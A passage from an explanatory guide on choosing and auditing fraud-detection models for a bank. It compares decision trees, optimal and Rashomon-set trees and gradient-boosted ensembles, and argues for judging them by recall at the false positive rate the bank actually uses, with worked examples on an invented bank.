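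A third weakness is that a small tree produces few distinct scores. The invented bank has decided to flag 1 percent of legitimate payments, which is 99 in this sample. The 15 percent leaf contains 340 legitimate payments, so flagging all of it gives a false positive rate of 3.4 percent and a recall of 0.60. The tree gives all 400 payments in the leaf the same score, so it can't rank them. If the bank picked 117 of them at random, it would flag about 99 legitimate payments and catch about 18 frauds, for a recall of 0.18. It could add questions to split the leaf, which would create more rules, or rank the payments in it by something simple such as the amount.

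Finally, a tree is only as readable as its features. "Vendor risk index above 0.63" is a short condition, but analysts can't explain it if the vendor won't say how it calculates the index. Features that combine many inputs by a statistical formula are also hard to explain, though some of the stronger CART variants in *Talking Trees* used them and did better on individual tasks. Before growing the tree, the bank should remove any feature that an analyst couldn't explain to a colleague, or at least find out how much recall it would lose by doing so.

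### Searching for the best whole tree

Since the 1980s, people have tended to judge decision trees by how well CART does. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin replies that the B applies to CART. CART may miss a more accurate tree of the same size.

Finding the best decision tree is hard because there are so many possible trees. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) presented what they call the first practical algorithm for finding the best tree with yes-or-no features. Its successor, GOSDT, minimises the share of cases the tree gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1 percent of all cases. For one classic test problem, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a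 CART tree with 16 leaves and a GOSDT tree with nine.

GOSDT can rule out many trees without building them. Suppose it has found a tree that makes 45 errors, and can prove that any tree of the same size starting with a certain question makes at least 50. It can then discard all of those trees. It also saves its results for reuse, because "new payee and over 1,000 euros" describes the same 400 payments whichever question comes first. When it finishes, it has proved that no tree scores better on the training data. If the user stops it early, it reports how far its current tree could be from the best, as *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) explains.

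Optimal trees are usually only modestly more accurate than greedy ones. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier work that found an average gap of 1 to 2 percentage points, with up to 10 points on some datasets. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison, used 109 real datasets and found that optimal trees were smaller and more accurate on average, and that the difference did not shrink with more data. Without a depth limit, CART could match or beat them in accuracy, but with much larger trees. So the main benefit for a bank is better accuracy from a tree small enough to audit.

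The older methods were too slow for many practical problems, but this has changed quickly. Babbar and colleagues' SPLIT searches thoroughly for the first few questions and chooses the lower ones greedily, because greedy choices near the leaves do little harm. On a bike-rental dataset it took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT, and a simpler version took about one second. Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, use a changing shortlist of features and merge payments that look identical on them. Their five datasets include 786,363 synthetic card transactions. At depth 4, the median run took 18 seconds, while the standard optimal method mostly hit the 10-minute limit. They ran trees down to depth 7, but the best test accuracy came at depths 3 to 5 on every dataset, which is another reason to keep the tree shallow.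 Because their method uses a shortlist, it can't guarantee that the tree is the best one over all features.

The studies mostly score trees by accuracy, so a bank can't rely on these results directly. In the bank's sample, flagging the 15 percent leaf would add 340 false alerts and remove only 60 errors, so an optimal tree for accuracy would flag nothing. With a leaf penalty of 0.02, common in the published timings, each leaf counts as much as 200 errors, more than all the fraud in the sample. The bank has to set the program to treat a missed fraud as worse than a false alert. Flagging the leaf becomes worthwhile once a missed fraud counts as much as six false alerts. Van der Linden and colleagues see this as a strength of optimal methods, which can minimise such a weighted error directly, while CART needs a substitute measure like Gini impurity. Tu and Fan's software can also weight errors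 unequally, though their published tests don't use that version.

### Many trees that are nearly as good

Most datasets don't have one clearly best tree. The Rashomon set is the set of all trees that score within a chosen margin of the best one. If the best tree scores 0.200 (errors plus leaf penalty) and the margin is 3 percent, the set contains every tree that scores 0.206 or less.

A bank can use the set to choose a tree for reasons that are hard to put into a formula. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as fairness, the use of particular features, and agreement with what experts know about causes. Once the program has listed the trees, the bank can find the one that does best on a second criterion in a single pass through the list. The invented bank could throw out all trees that use the vendor's risk index, then take the one closest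 to the tree its auditors approved last year. The set would also help with instability, because if two frauds change which tree scores best, last year's tree is probably still in the set, and the bank has good grounds for keeping it.

Until recently, listing the whole set was impractical for all but small problems. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth 4. PRAXIS avoids most of them by quickly estimating how good a partly built tree could become and dropping it if the estimate is too poor. On a credit dataset with 30,000 cases and 225 yes-or-no features, PRAXIS took 26 seconds, while an exact method called SORTeD took about 18 hours. The estimate can be wrong, so PRAXIS may miss some trees, but it found at least 98 percent of them on average on every dataset where Heile and colleagues could check. PRAXIS can also find a single good tree quickly. On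 a news dataset, it found the optimal tree in under three minutes, while an established exact solver took more than 20 hours. SORTeD, described in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), has the advantage of producing trees in order from best to worst, so a bank can stop after the first thousand.

Most of these programs accept only yes-or-no features, so someone has to choose a few thresholds for the amount beforehand. If they cut it at the quartiles, the program can never find a rule about the largest 1 percent of payments, where a fraud team might well look first. In *ArborEnum*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) published a method that can use every threshold in the data. They found that coarse thresholds can hide important features and many good trees. On a credit dataset with about 175,000 possible thresholds, the exact version did not finish within 100 hours and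 128 gigabytes of memory, but an approximate version took about a minute. Finer thresholds may not matter much for accuracy. When Tu and Fan went from 5 to 100 intervals per feature, test accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, and the median time increased from 1.5 seconds to two minutes. Finer thresholds could matter more for rare fraud in the tail of a distribution, and a bank can check this on its own data by adding a few high thresholds.

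Trees in the Rashomon set have nearly the same score but can disagree about individual payments, and *ArborEnum* counts these conflicts for each dataset. The tree that the bank picked may therefore suspend an honest customer's transfer that an equally good tree would have let through. The rule accurately explains why the bank stopped the payment, but not why the bank was using that rule. So the bank should record how it chose the tree and which alternatives it rejected. When the good trees disagree about a payment, the bank could have an analyst review the alert before suspending anything, since the data don't settle whether the payment is suspicious.

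## Train a gradient-boosted ensemble and count what a reader must check

The shallow tree gave the 400 riskiest payments in the bank's sample the same score, although 340 of them were legitimate. A boosted ensemble adds more small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The statistician Jerome Friedman developed the method, and *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes the version that most people now use.

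### Boosting the bank's sample, one tree at a time

The program first gives every payment the same score, the overall fraud rate of 1 percent. It stores this rate as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of fraud divided by the chance of no fraud, which is ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.595. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50 percent. The program uses log-odds because it can add any number of corrections to them and still convert the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

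Next it computes each payment's residual, which is the actual outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate) minus the predicted probability. The residual is 0.99 for each fraud and −0.01 for each legitimate payment. The residuals in a group of payments add up to the number of frauds in the group minus the number the model predicted.

The program then grows a small tree to separate payments with high residuals from payments with low ones. For each group that a question would create, XGBoost squares the sum of the residuals and divides it by the sum of p(1 − p), where p is each payment's current probability. It adds the results for the groups and chooses the question with the largest total. In the first round, if the user sets no extra penalties, this ranks questions in the same order as Gini impurity, so "new payee" comes first again. Suppose the tree has the same three leaves as before.

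Each leaf needs a value to add to the log-odds. The formula is the sum of the residuals divided by the sum of p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for every payment at this stage:

| Leaf | Frauds | Frauds predicted | Sum of residuals | Sum of p(1 − p) | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New payee, over 1,000 euros | 60 | 4 | 56 | 3.96 | 14.14 |
| New payee, 1,000 euros or less | 20 | 16 | 4 | 15.84 | 0.25 |
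| Known payee | 20 | 80 | −60 | 79.2 | −0.76 |

This is one step of Newton's method, which estimates how far to move by dividing a slope by a curvature, as Google's *Gradient boosting (optional unit)* explains. The estimate can be far too large. Adding 14.14 to −4.595 would give the payments in the top leaf a fraud probability of 99.99 percent, but the true rate there is 15 percent.

The learning rate prevents this by shrinking every step. At a rate of 0.1, the top leaf adds 1.414, which brings its log-odds to −3.181, or a probability of about 4 percent. The probability for payments to known payees falls from 1 percent to 0.93 percent.

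XGBoost also lets the user add a constant, λ, to the denominator. With λ = 1, the top leaf's value falls from 14.14 to 11.29. The value of a leaf with three frauds in ten payments falls much further, from 29.3 to 2.6, so λ keeps the model from relying too much on tiny groups. A second constant, γ, sets the minimum improvement a split must make for XGBoost to keep it.

The second tree fits new residuals because the first tree changed the probabilities. Suppose it splits on whether the bank has seen the customer's phone before. In the sample, 2,000 payments came from unfamiliar phones and 79 of them were frauds, while the first tree's probabilities for those payments add up to 25. The leaf value is the difference, 54, divided by about 24.5, or 2.2, and the learning rate cuts it to 0.22. For two transfers of 1,800 euros to new payees, which the shallow tree put in the same leaf, the fraud probability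 rises from 4.0 to 4.9 percent if the phone is unfamiliar and drops to 3.7 percent if it is familiar.

The corrections get smaller as the predictions improve. If later trees only picked out the same 400 payments, the predicted fraud probability for those payments would be 5.2 percent after the second tree and 11 percent after the tenth, and would settle near 15 percent. In practice, the program uses most rounds to fit other patterns.

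An ensemble that keeps adding trees eventually fits noise in the training data, so most users stop early. They set aside some payments, check the error on them after each round, and stop when the error no longer falls. The code example in *Monotonic Constraints*, a page of XGBoost's documentation, allows up to 1,000 rounds and stops after 10 without improvement. The number of trees therefore depends on the data, unless the bank sets a lower limit.

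The payments set aside for testing should be later than the ones used for training, because the invented bank wants to stop new fraud in real time. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study, contrasts this use with an investigator's search for fraud among past transactions in the same data. The investigator can test a model on a random sample, but for real-time use a random sample would make the model look better than it will be.

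Two other properties of XGBoost matter to a reviewer. It can offer each tree only a random selection of the features. Chen and Guestrin report that, according to user feedback, this prevents overfitting even better than sampling the payments. XGBoost also learns which branch a payment should follow when a value is missing. If the bank has no phone identifier for a customer, the program uses whichever branch reduced the error more in training, so a reviewer should ask what happens to customers with gaps in their records.

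### Why adding trees helps

Each question in a single tree splits the payments into smaller groups, and after four or five questions many leaves hold too few payments for a reliable estimate. Each tree in an ensemble starts again with the whole sample, so the ensemble can use a weak sign of fraud without first splitting the data into small groups.

Suppose a payment with none of ten signs has a 1 percent chance of being fraudulent, and each sign independently multiplies the odds of fraud by 1.5. A payment with all ten signs then has a 37 percent chance. A depth-3 tree can check at most three signs on any path, and three signs alone raise the chance to only about 3 percent.

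Ensembles also capture interactions, where one feature matters more in the presence of another. The XGBoost documentation page *Feature Interaction Constraints* describes the features along one path of a tree as interacting, since the leaf value depends on all of them. An unfamiliar phone can therefore add more to the score when the payee is also new. But the program chooses one question at a time, as CART does, and XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* warns that this approach can fail on patterns that no single feature reveals.

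The third benefit is a finer ranking. The two trees above give up to six different scores, and a few hundred trees can give nearly every payment its own score. The bank can then flag the riskiest of the 400 payments in the top leaf instead of choosing among them at random.

A boosted ensemble can predict much better than a single tree. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) gives an example in which a tree with four rules explained 28 percent of the variation in household income among people it had not been fitted to, and 500 boosted trees of depth 6 explained 55 percent. The survey covered 4,000 respondents and had 15,000 variables, far more variables than most fraud models use, so it suited a method that combines many weak predictors.

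### How boosted trees compare with newer models

Boosted trees were the standard choice for tabular data for years. Chen and Guestrin found that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published by the competition site Kaggle in 2015 used XGBoost. Tabular foundation models are now the most accurate on the standard benchmarks. Developers train such a model once, usually on synthetic tables. A bank then gives it a table of past payments with known outcomes, and the model predicts the outcomes of new payments without further training.

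*Seldon TFM family* (2026), from the company Neuralk-AI, reports that these foundation models led the public TabArena leaderboard on 16 November 2026, ahead of tuned tree ensembles. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), from Prior Labs, reports that such models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks with randomly split data. Both companies sell foundation models, but the leaderboard is independent of Neuralk-AI.

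A bank's fraud data differ from these benchmarks, most obviously in size. *Beyond IID* compared 11 models on 142 datasets. The foundation models were competitive or better on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but tuned tree ensembles and conventional neural networks beat them on larger tables. The invented bank collects 100,000 payments in one month. The tree ensembles and conventional networks also did better on grouped data, where the test cases come from customers, hospitals or countries absent from training. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops the TabPFN foundation models, so they had no commercial reason to find this weakness. Only 22 of the datasets had more than 100,000 rows, though, and the gap is closing. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5, released three months later, ranked first overall on the same benchmark, although tuned neural networks, rather than boosted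 trees, still did best on the large, grouped and time-ordered datasets.

Rare fraud might also favour the newer models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models as loan defaults became rarer. At a default rate of 15 percent, the foundation model TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.783, and CatBoost, another boosting program, had 0.770. At 0.25 percent, the figures were 0.718 and 0.683, and CatBoost did worse than logistic regression. The study attributes the drop to boosting having fewer defaults to split. The invented bank records 12,000 frauds a year, so it may not have this problem, but a merchant with 50 confirmed frauds might.

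Boosted trees therefore remain a reasonable candidate for the accurate model in a bank's comparison, though other models may beat them. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, still treats XGBoost and the similar LightGBM as strong baselines that many firms use. Replacing them with a foundation model would not help a reviewer. The larger of Neuralk-AI's two published models has about 213 million parameters and no list of conditions to read.

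### Counting the conditions

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, proposes three measures of audit load, which he uses to compare a compact model of his own with XGBoost and others:

- Model units are the non-zero coefficients in the final model. In a tree or an ensemble of trees, these are the leaf values.
- Model inspection units are the conditions that a reviewer must read to check the whole model. In a tree, this means writing out every path and counting its conditions.
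- Instance inspection units are the conditions consulted for one prediction, averaged over the test cases.

The three-leaf tree from the bank's sample has two paths with two conditions and one path with one, so five in total. Of the 10,000 payments, 8,000 need one condition and 2,000 need two, an average of 1.2. For full trees, the counts follow from the depth and the number of trees:

| Model | Model units | Conditions in the whole model | Conditions per prediction |
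|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's three-leaf tree | 3 | 5 | 1.2 |
| One full tree of depth 3 | 8 | 24 | 3 |
| 200 full trees of depth 4 | 3,200 | 12,800 | 800 |
| 500 full trees of depth 6 | 32,000 | 192,000 | 3,000 |

The ensemble in the last row is the same size as the one in Liu and colleagues' income example, and Rotterdam's former benefits model also had 500 trees. A reviewer who needed ten seconds per condition would take four minutes to check the depth-3 tree and about 533 hours, or 13 working weeks, to check the large ensemble. Checking a single alert by hand would take 30 seconds with the tree and more than eight hours with the ensemble, and the invented bank raises about 39 alerts a day.

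These figures are upper limits, because many trees in a real ensemble stop before the maximum depth. On 12 mostly clinical datasets of 87 to 11,500 rows, Krishnamoorthy found that XGBoost models had between 211 and 9,608 conditions, with an average of 1,773, and that a prediction used 279 on average. A bank with a million payments can support a much larger model. Even 1,773 conditions would take about five hours to read at the same speed, which is possible for an annual review but not for each alert.

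Krishnamoorthy points out that the measures count conditions but don't account for how hard each one is to understand. "Amount over 1,000 euros" and "vendor risk index above 0.63" each count as one condition. The counts also leave out the work of adding up 500 leaf values for each of the large ensemble's scores.

The ensemble is even harder to check because its trees reuse the same features. Boosting never revises earlier trees, so it corrects their mistakes by adding more trees on those features. Krishnamoorthy gives the example of a heart-disease model in which one measurement might appear in 30 trees at 15 different thresholds, combined with different features each time. The payment amount would probably be scattered across a fraud model in the same way, and a reviewer would have to collect every tree that uses it to see how it affects the score.

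### Constraints that hold across every tree

A bank can require the ensemble to have certain properties and check those, even though it can't make 192,000 conditions readable. The most common requirement is a monotonic constraint. If the bank sets an increasing constraint on the payment amount, a larger amount can never lower the score if all other features stay the same. In XGBoost, this takes one extra setting, with 1 for an increasing constraint, −1 for a decreasing one and 0 for none. Koklev (2025) explains in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* that XGBoost enforces the constraint by rejecting splits that would break it and limiting the leaf values.

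Without the constraint, an ensemble might flag a transfer of 1,800 euros and release an otherwise identical one of 1,900 because of some quirk in the training data. A bank would struggle to defend that to a customer. With the constraint, a reviewer knows, without reading any of the 500 trees, that a larger amount never lowers the fraud score if all other features stay the same. But if the model also uses the amount divided by the customer's average payment, a larger amount raises both features, so the bank has to constrain both to get the guarantee it wants.

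Constraints often reduce accuracy only slightly. Koklev compared constrained and unconstrained models on five credit datasets with three boosting programs. The loss in AUC ranged from nothing to 2.9 percent, and was generally below 0.2 percent on the large datasets. The largest losses were on a set of Polish company accounts with 7,352 training examples, 41 of 64 features constrained and a bankruptcy rate of 4.7 percent. AUC fell by only 2 to 3 percent on that dataset, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on the rare positive cases, fell by 14 to 16 percent. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, since a dataset with 105,000 training examples and a 6.7 percent rate of financial distress showed no clear loss on that measure. A bank with plenty of data and a few well-chosen constraints will probably lose little accuracy, but it should measure the loss in recall at its own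 operating point, because AUC could hide it.

Choosing the direction of a constraint is harder for fraud than for credit. Few people dispute that more missed payments make a borrower riskier. But thieves often test a stolen card with a very small purchase, so a rule that risk can only rise with the amount would stop the model from learning that pattern. Koklev also set some constraints in the wrong direction on purpose and found that they hurt the model's performance. It is safer to constrain only the features whose effect is clear, as Koklev did.

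Monotonic constraints do not reduce any of the three counts. Hu, Aramideh and two colleagues, who work on model risk at Wells Fargo, write in *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* (2023) that a monotone XGBoost model is easy to fit but "still a black box".

Cutting the 500 trees from depth 6 to depth 3 lowers the number of conditions from 192,000 to 12,000 for the whole model, and from 3,000 to 1,500 for each prediction. But *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) recommends adding more trees when the trees are shallower. With 1,000 trees, the whole model would have 24,000 conditions, and each prediction would use 3,000 again.

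Shallow trees mainly help by limiting how many features can interact. With 20 features, trees of depth 6 allow 60,459 combinations of up to six features. Depth 3 allows 1,350, and depth 2 allows 210, which is few enough to plot and inspect one by one. At depth 1 features don't interact, so all the trees that use the payment amount add up to a single curve. The study limits its trees to depth 3 for this reason and finds that well-configured shallow ensembles often predict well enough.

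A bank can also leave features out or specify which ones may interact. It might let the phone and payee features combine but keep the customer's age out of every combination. Removing a feature altogether gives a stronger guarantee, although the ensemble may still pick up some of the same information from related features, as it could with postcode and income. Auditors can check these limits with a short program that lists the features on each of the 32,000 paths and reports any combination the bank has forbidden.

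## Measure the accuracy gap at the false positive rate in use

A boosted ensemble is worth the work of auditing it only if it catches fraud that the shallow tree misses. Researchers and vendors usually report that advantage as a difference in AUC. A bank can learn little from this figure, because most of the area under a ROC curve comes from thresholds at which the bank would stop a large share of its honest customers.

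### Why a small AUC gap settles little

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, both from 0 to 1. The hypothetical bank flags at most 1 percent of legitimate payments, so it uses only the part of the curve where the false positive rate is 0.01 or lower. Even a model that caught every fraud in that range would get only 0.01 of its AUC from it.

Suppose the ensemble's recall is 0.07 higher than the tree's throughout that strip. This adds 0.07 × 0.01, or 0.0007, to its AUC. A paper that rounds to two decimals would probably report the same AUC for both models, yet the bank would catch 70 more frauds a month with the ensemble.

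A much larger AUC gap can make no difference at the false positive rate a bank uses. Suppose the two models have the same recall except at false positive rates between 30 and 80 percent, where the ensemble's is 0.02 higher. The ensemble's AUC is then 0.01 higher, 14 times the previous gap, but the bank would have to flag more than 30 percent of legitimate payments before the ensemble caught more fraud than the tree.

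AUC can rise more from a change that catches no extra fraud than from one that does. This follows from a formula in McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. AUC is 1 minus the average, across all frauds, of the share of legitimate payments that score higher than the fraud. Suppose 60 percent of legitimate payments outscore one of the bank's 1,000 frauds, and a new model cuts that to 40 percent. AUC rises by 0.2/1,000, or 0.0002, but the bank still lets the fraud through. If the new model instead cuts the share for a fraud from 1.5 percent to 0.5 percent, moving it past the bank's threshold, the bank now catches it, but AUC rises by only 0.00001.

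McDermott and colleagues still recommend AUC for comparing models when nobody knows how people will use them. But a bank replacing its fraud model knows at least roughly how it will use the new one.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate, and partial AUC

The most direct measure is recall at the false positive rate the bank uses. The bank sets each model's threshold so that it flags 990 of the 99,000 legitimate payments, then counts the frauds each model catches. If analysts' time is the limit, the bank can compare the models at the same number of alerts instead.

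This measure depends on a single point on the curve, which is a weakness because the bank's threshold will move. Baker, Bosch and colleagues, in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, defend AUC against its critics but accept that some thresholds matter more than others. They suggest looking at performance around the chosen threshold, since a model that works well across a range of thresholds is more likely to keep working when the data change.

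Partial AUC measures the area under the ROC curve only up to a chosen false positive rate. Dividing that area by the chosen rate gives the average recall over that range. If the ensemble's area up to 1 percent is 0.0017 and the tree's is 0.0012, their average recalls are 0.17 and 0.12. Some software reports a rescaled version in which random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On that scale, the two models would score about 0.583 and 0.558, so a difference of 0.05 in average recall looks half as big. Average recall is easier to explain to a committee.

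The accuracy gap between two models can depend heavily on the measure. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) compares two models that predict which parts of an antibody bind to their target. Their AUCs are 0.89 and 0.87, a gap of 0.02. On rescaled partial AUC, up to a false positive rate of 10 percent, the gap is 0.07, which works out to an average recall about 0.13 higher within that range. Richardson and colleagues advise setting the limit at the highest false positive rate that would be acceptable in use. For a bank, 10 percent is far too high, and 1 or 2 percent would be more suitable.

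A bank whose analysts can review only 30 alerts a day might prefer *Partial VOROS* (2025), which extends partial AUC to include a range of costs, a minimum precision and a cap on alerts. Training a model to maximise partial AUC directly is harder than training it to maximise the full AUC, according to *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (2025). But the bank can train its models in the usual way and use partial AUC to choose among their settings.

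### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many fraud researchers prefer the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it, PR-AUC. The usual reason, given in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), is that legitimate cases are so numerous that even many false alerts produce a low false positive rate, so a ROC curve can look good when most alerts are wrong. *FraudBench* also favours PR-AUC for fraud.

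A model with a high AUC can still flag many legitimate payments. In *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026), LightGBM had an AUC of 0.949 on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments, but its precision was only 0.27 at a recall of 0.84. At that dataset's fraud rate of 3.5 percent, it would flag about 8 percent of legitimate payments. *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (2026) compared measures on three datasets, one of them card fraud, and found that weak models also got high AUCs. It recommends the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely predictions and outcomes agree, and F2, an average of precision and recall that gives more weight to recall.

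Richardson and colleagues think the case against AUC rests on a misunderstanding. They simulated models with fixed abilities and changed only how rare the positive cases were. AUC stayed the same, while PR-AUC changed drastically. At one point on the ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with one positive for every nine negatives, and 0.39 with one for every 99. The reason is that precision depends on the fraud rate as well as on the model:

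precision = (recall × fraud rate) ÷ (recall × fraud rate + false positive rate × (1 − fraud rate))

At the invented bank this gives 0.0018 ÷ 0.0117, or 15 percent, as before. Anyone who knows the fraud rate can therefore work out the precision-recall curve from the ROC curve. A PR-AUC measured on data with 7 percent fraud is a poor estimate of the PR-AUC at a bank with 0.07 percent.

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 publications claiming that PR-AUC is better when positives are rare. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. They prove that the measures differ instead in how they weight ranking mistakes. AUC counts every mistake equally, while PR-AUC gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking.

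A bank acts only on the top of the ranking, which is a good argument for PR-AUC, however rare fraud is. But McDermott and colleagues also show that PR-AUC tends to favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. If fraud is five times as common among new customers as among old ones, a bank that selects models by PR-AUC may get one that improves the ranking only for new customers. The effect was strong in their simulations and fairly mild in the four real datasets they tested, where the groups differed less.

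PR-AUC also covers far more of the curve than the bank uses. If a model catches 25 percent of fraud at the bank's threshold, three quarters of the precision-recall curve lies beyond that point. PR-AUC is also imprecise when there are few frauds, as *Resolving power* (2023) explains. AUC and PR-AUC always agree on the better model if one model's curve lies above the other's throughout, so the choice between them matters only when the curves cross. In *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce*, LightGBM had the highest AUC, XGBoost the highest PR-AUC and a random forest the highest precision.

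A bank should compare the models by recall at its own false positive rate and use partial AUC to check that the result holds at nearby rates. It should then calculate precision at its own fraud rate, so that analysts know what share of alerts to expect to be fraud.

### RIFF: rules and an ensemble at 1 percent false positives

*RIFF* (Martins, Bravo and colleagues, 2024), from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, is the most relevant study for this choice. It describes a method for turning decision trees into a short list of fraud rules that stays within a fixed false positive rate.

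The program starts with two samples of the training data, each with the share of fraud raised to 30 percent. It grows a tree on one sample and turns every leaf into a candidate rule. It then picks the candidate with the highest precision on the other sample, sets aside the payments that rule flags, recalculates the precision of the other candidates on the remaining payments, and picks again. It stops when the chosen rules together exceed the limit on false positives, which Martins and colleagues set at 1 percent. Raising the share of fraud inflates the precision of every rule but does not change how the rules rank.

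The recalculation matters when rules from several trees overlap. Suppose rule A flags 100 payments, 50 of them fraudulent, and rule B flags 100, 40 of them fraudulent. If A has already flagged 30 of B's frauds and 10 of its legitimate payments, B adds only 10 frauds among 60 new alerts. Its precision drops from 40 to 17 percent, and RIFF will select any rule with higher precision on the remaining payments before B.

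The last rule usually takes the total over the limit, so RIFF applies it to a random subset of the payments it matches, much as the invented bank could flag 117 of the 400 payments in its tree's top leaf. Random selection makes the comparison between methods fair, but a bank would struggle to explain to a customer that it had stopped their payment at random.

Martins and colleagues tested CART with and without RIFF, along with FIGS and FIGU, which each grow several small trees. FIGS adds up the trees' scores. At each step, it either splits an existing leaf or starts a new tree, whichever helps more. Martins and colleagues designed FIGU, a variant of FIGS, to reduce the overlap between rules from different trees. Their boosted ensemble was LightGBM.

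They used three datasets. Bank Account Fraud, or BAF, contains a million synthetic bank account applications, 1 percent of them fraudulent. The second contains 3.5 million real transactions from an undisclosed source, 7 percent of them fraudulent, and came with rules that data scientists had tuned by hand. The third covers credit-card default instead of fraud, and contains 30,000 Taiwanese customers, 22 percent of whom defaulted. They split the first two by time and the third at random. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

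| Model | Synthetic account fraud | Real transactions | Taiwanese card defaults | Rules (real transactions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.252 | 0.531 | 0.084 | – |
| FIGS | 0.210 | 0.394 | 0.067 | – |
| CART with RIFF | 0.184 | 0.362 | 0.139 | 17.8 |
| FIGU with RIFF | 0.155 | 0.382 | 0.104 | 3.4 |
| FIGS with RIFF | 0.158 | 0.311 | 0.136 | 9.2 |
| CART | 0.160 | 0.315 | 0.063 | – |
| Expert rules | – | 0.158 | – | 13 |

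LightGBM caught the most fraud on both datasets. If the invented bank got the same results, LightGBM would catch 68 more frauds a month than CART with RIFF going by the synthetic data, and 169 more going by the real data. It would catch 42 and 137 more than FIGS. The ensemble's advantage is substantial, and on the real transactions it is larger than the differences among most of the readable models.

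But the rules fitted by RIFF also did much better than the experts' rules. Replacing the experts' rules with CART and RIFF raised recall on the real transactions by 0.204, and switching to LightGBM added another 0.169. So a bank that still relies on handwritten rules may be able to get more than half of the improvement while keeping readable rules. FIGU with RIFF caught more than twice as much fraud as the experts' rules, with three or four rules instead of 13.

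Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Martins and colleagues ran each rule method with five random seeds. On the real transactions, plain CART's recall had a standard deviation of 0.075, so the differences between it and most of the other rule methods mean little. RIFF reduced this to 0.027, probably because it discards leaves that did well only by chance. RIFF improved CART on all three datasets but made FIGS worse on both fraud datasets.

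On the Taiwanese data, the rules beat LightGBM, 0.139 to 0.084. Ensembles may have less of an advantage on small datasets, but poor tuning could also explain the result. Martins and colleagues don't describe how they tuned LightGBM, so we can't rule that out.

The trees in the study had between 10 and 50 splits, so many were too big to fit on one page. A tree of depth 3 or 4 would probably catch less fraud than the table shows. Optimal trees might recover some of that loss.

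### Newer comparisons that include trees or rules

Few newer studies compare a tuned tree and a tuned ensemble at the same low false positive rate. *Comparison of Tree-Based Learning Methods for Fraud Detection in Motor Insurance* (Suda, Caruana and Grima, 2025) comes close. It uses 159,045 real insurance claims, 2 percent of them fraudulent, and tunes a single tree and four kinds of ensemble by cross-validation. With missed fraud penalized more heavily than false alarms, LightGBM had an AUC of 0.87, the single tree 0.84 and XGBoost 0.83.

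Their recall figures show a much larger gap, at 0.23 for the tree and 0.83 for LightGBM. But the tree wrongly flagged 4 percent of honest claims and LightGBM 21 percent, so much of the difference may come from the thresholds. An insurer can't tell from these numbers which model would catch more fraud if both wrongly flagged 4 percent of honest claims. LightGBM's precision was 8 percent, so an insurer would investigate about 12 claims for every fraud found. Suda and colleagues split the claims at random, and they caution that the fraud labels depend on how one insurer identified fraud.

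*Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs* (2026) compares models at the same workload, though its rules are handwritten. When reviewers checked the riskiest 2 percent of records, precision was 0.735 for boosting and 0.602 for the rules. Precision equals recall here because 2 percent of the records were fraudulent, so there were as many reviews as frauds. Boosting therefore caught about 13 percentage points more of the fraud, even though the people who wrote the rules knew how the simulator generated it.

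A third study shows how poorly a tree's rules can perform. In *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift*, Pande and Zeng (2026) took rules from a CART tree grown on the BAF data, allowing up to 5 percent false positives. The rules caught less than 1 percent of the fraud in the final month. Martins and colleagues caught 18 percent with CART and RIFF on BAF data, while allowing only 1 percent false positives.

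The difference probably comes from how the trees were built. Pande and Zeng took rules only from leaves that the tree labelled fraud, and when 1 percent of cases are fraudulent, few leaves qualify. RIFF raises the share of fraud in the data before growing the tree and considers every leaf. A bank that had tried only the first method might have concluded that trees can't detect fraud and that it needed an ensemble.

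### Benchmarks that mislead

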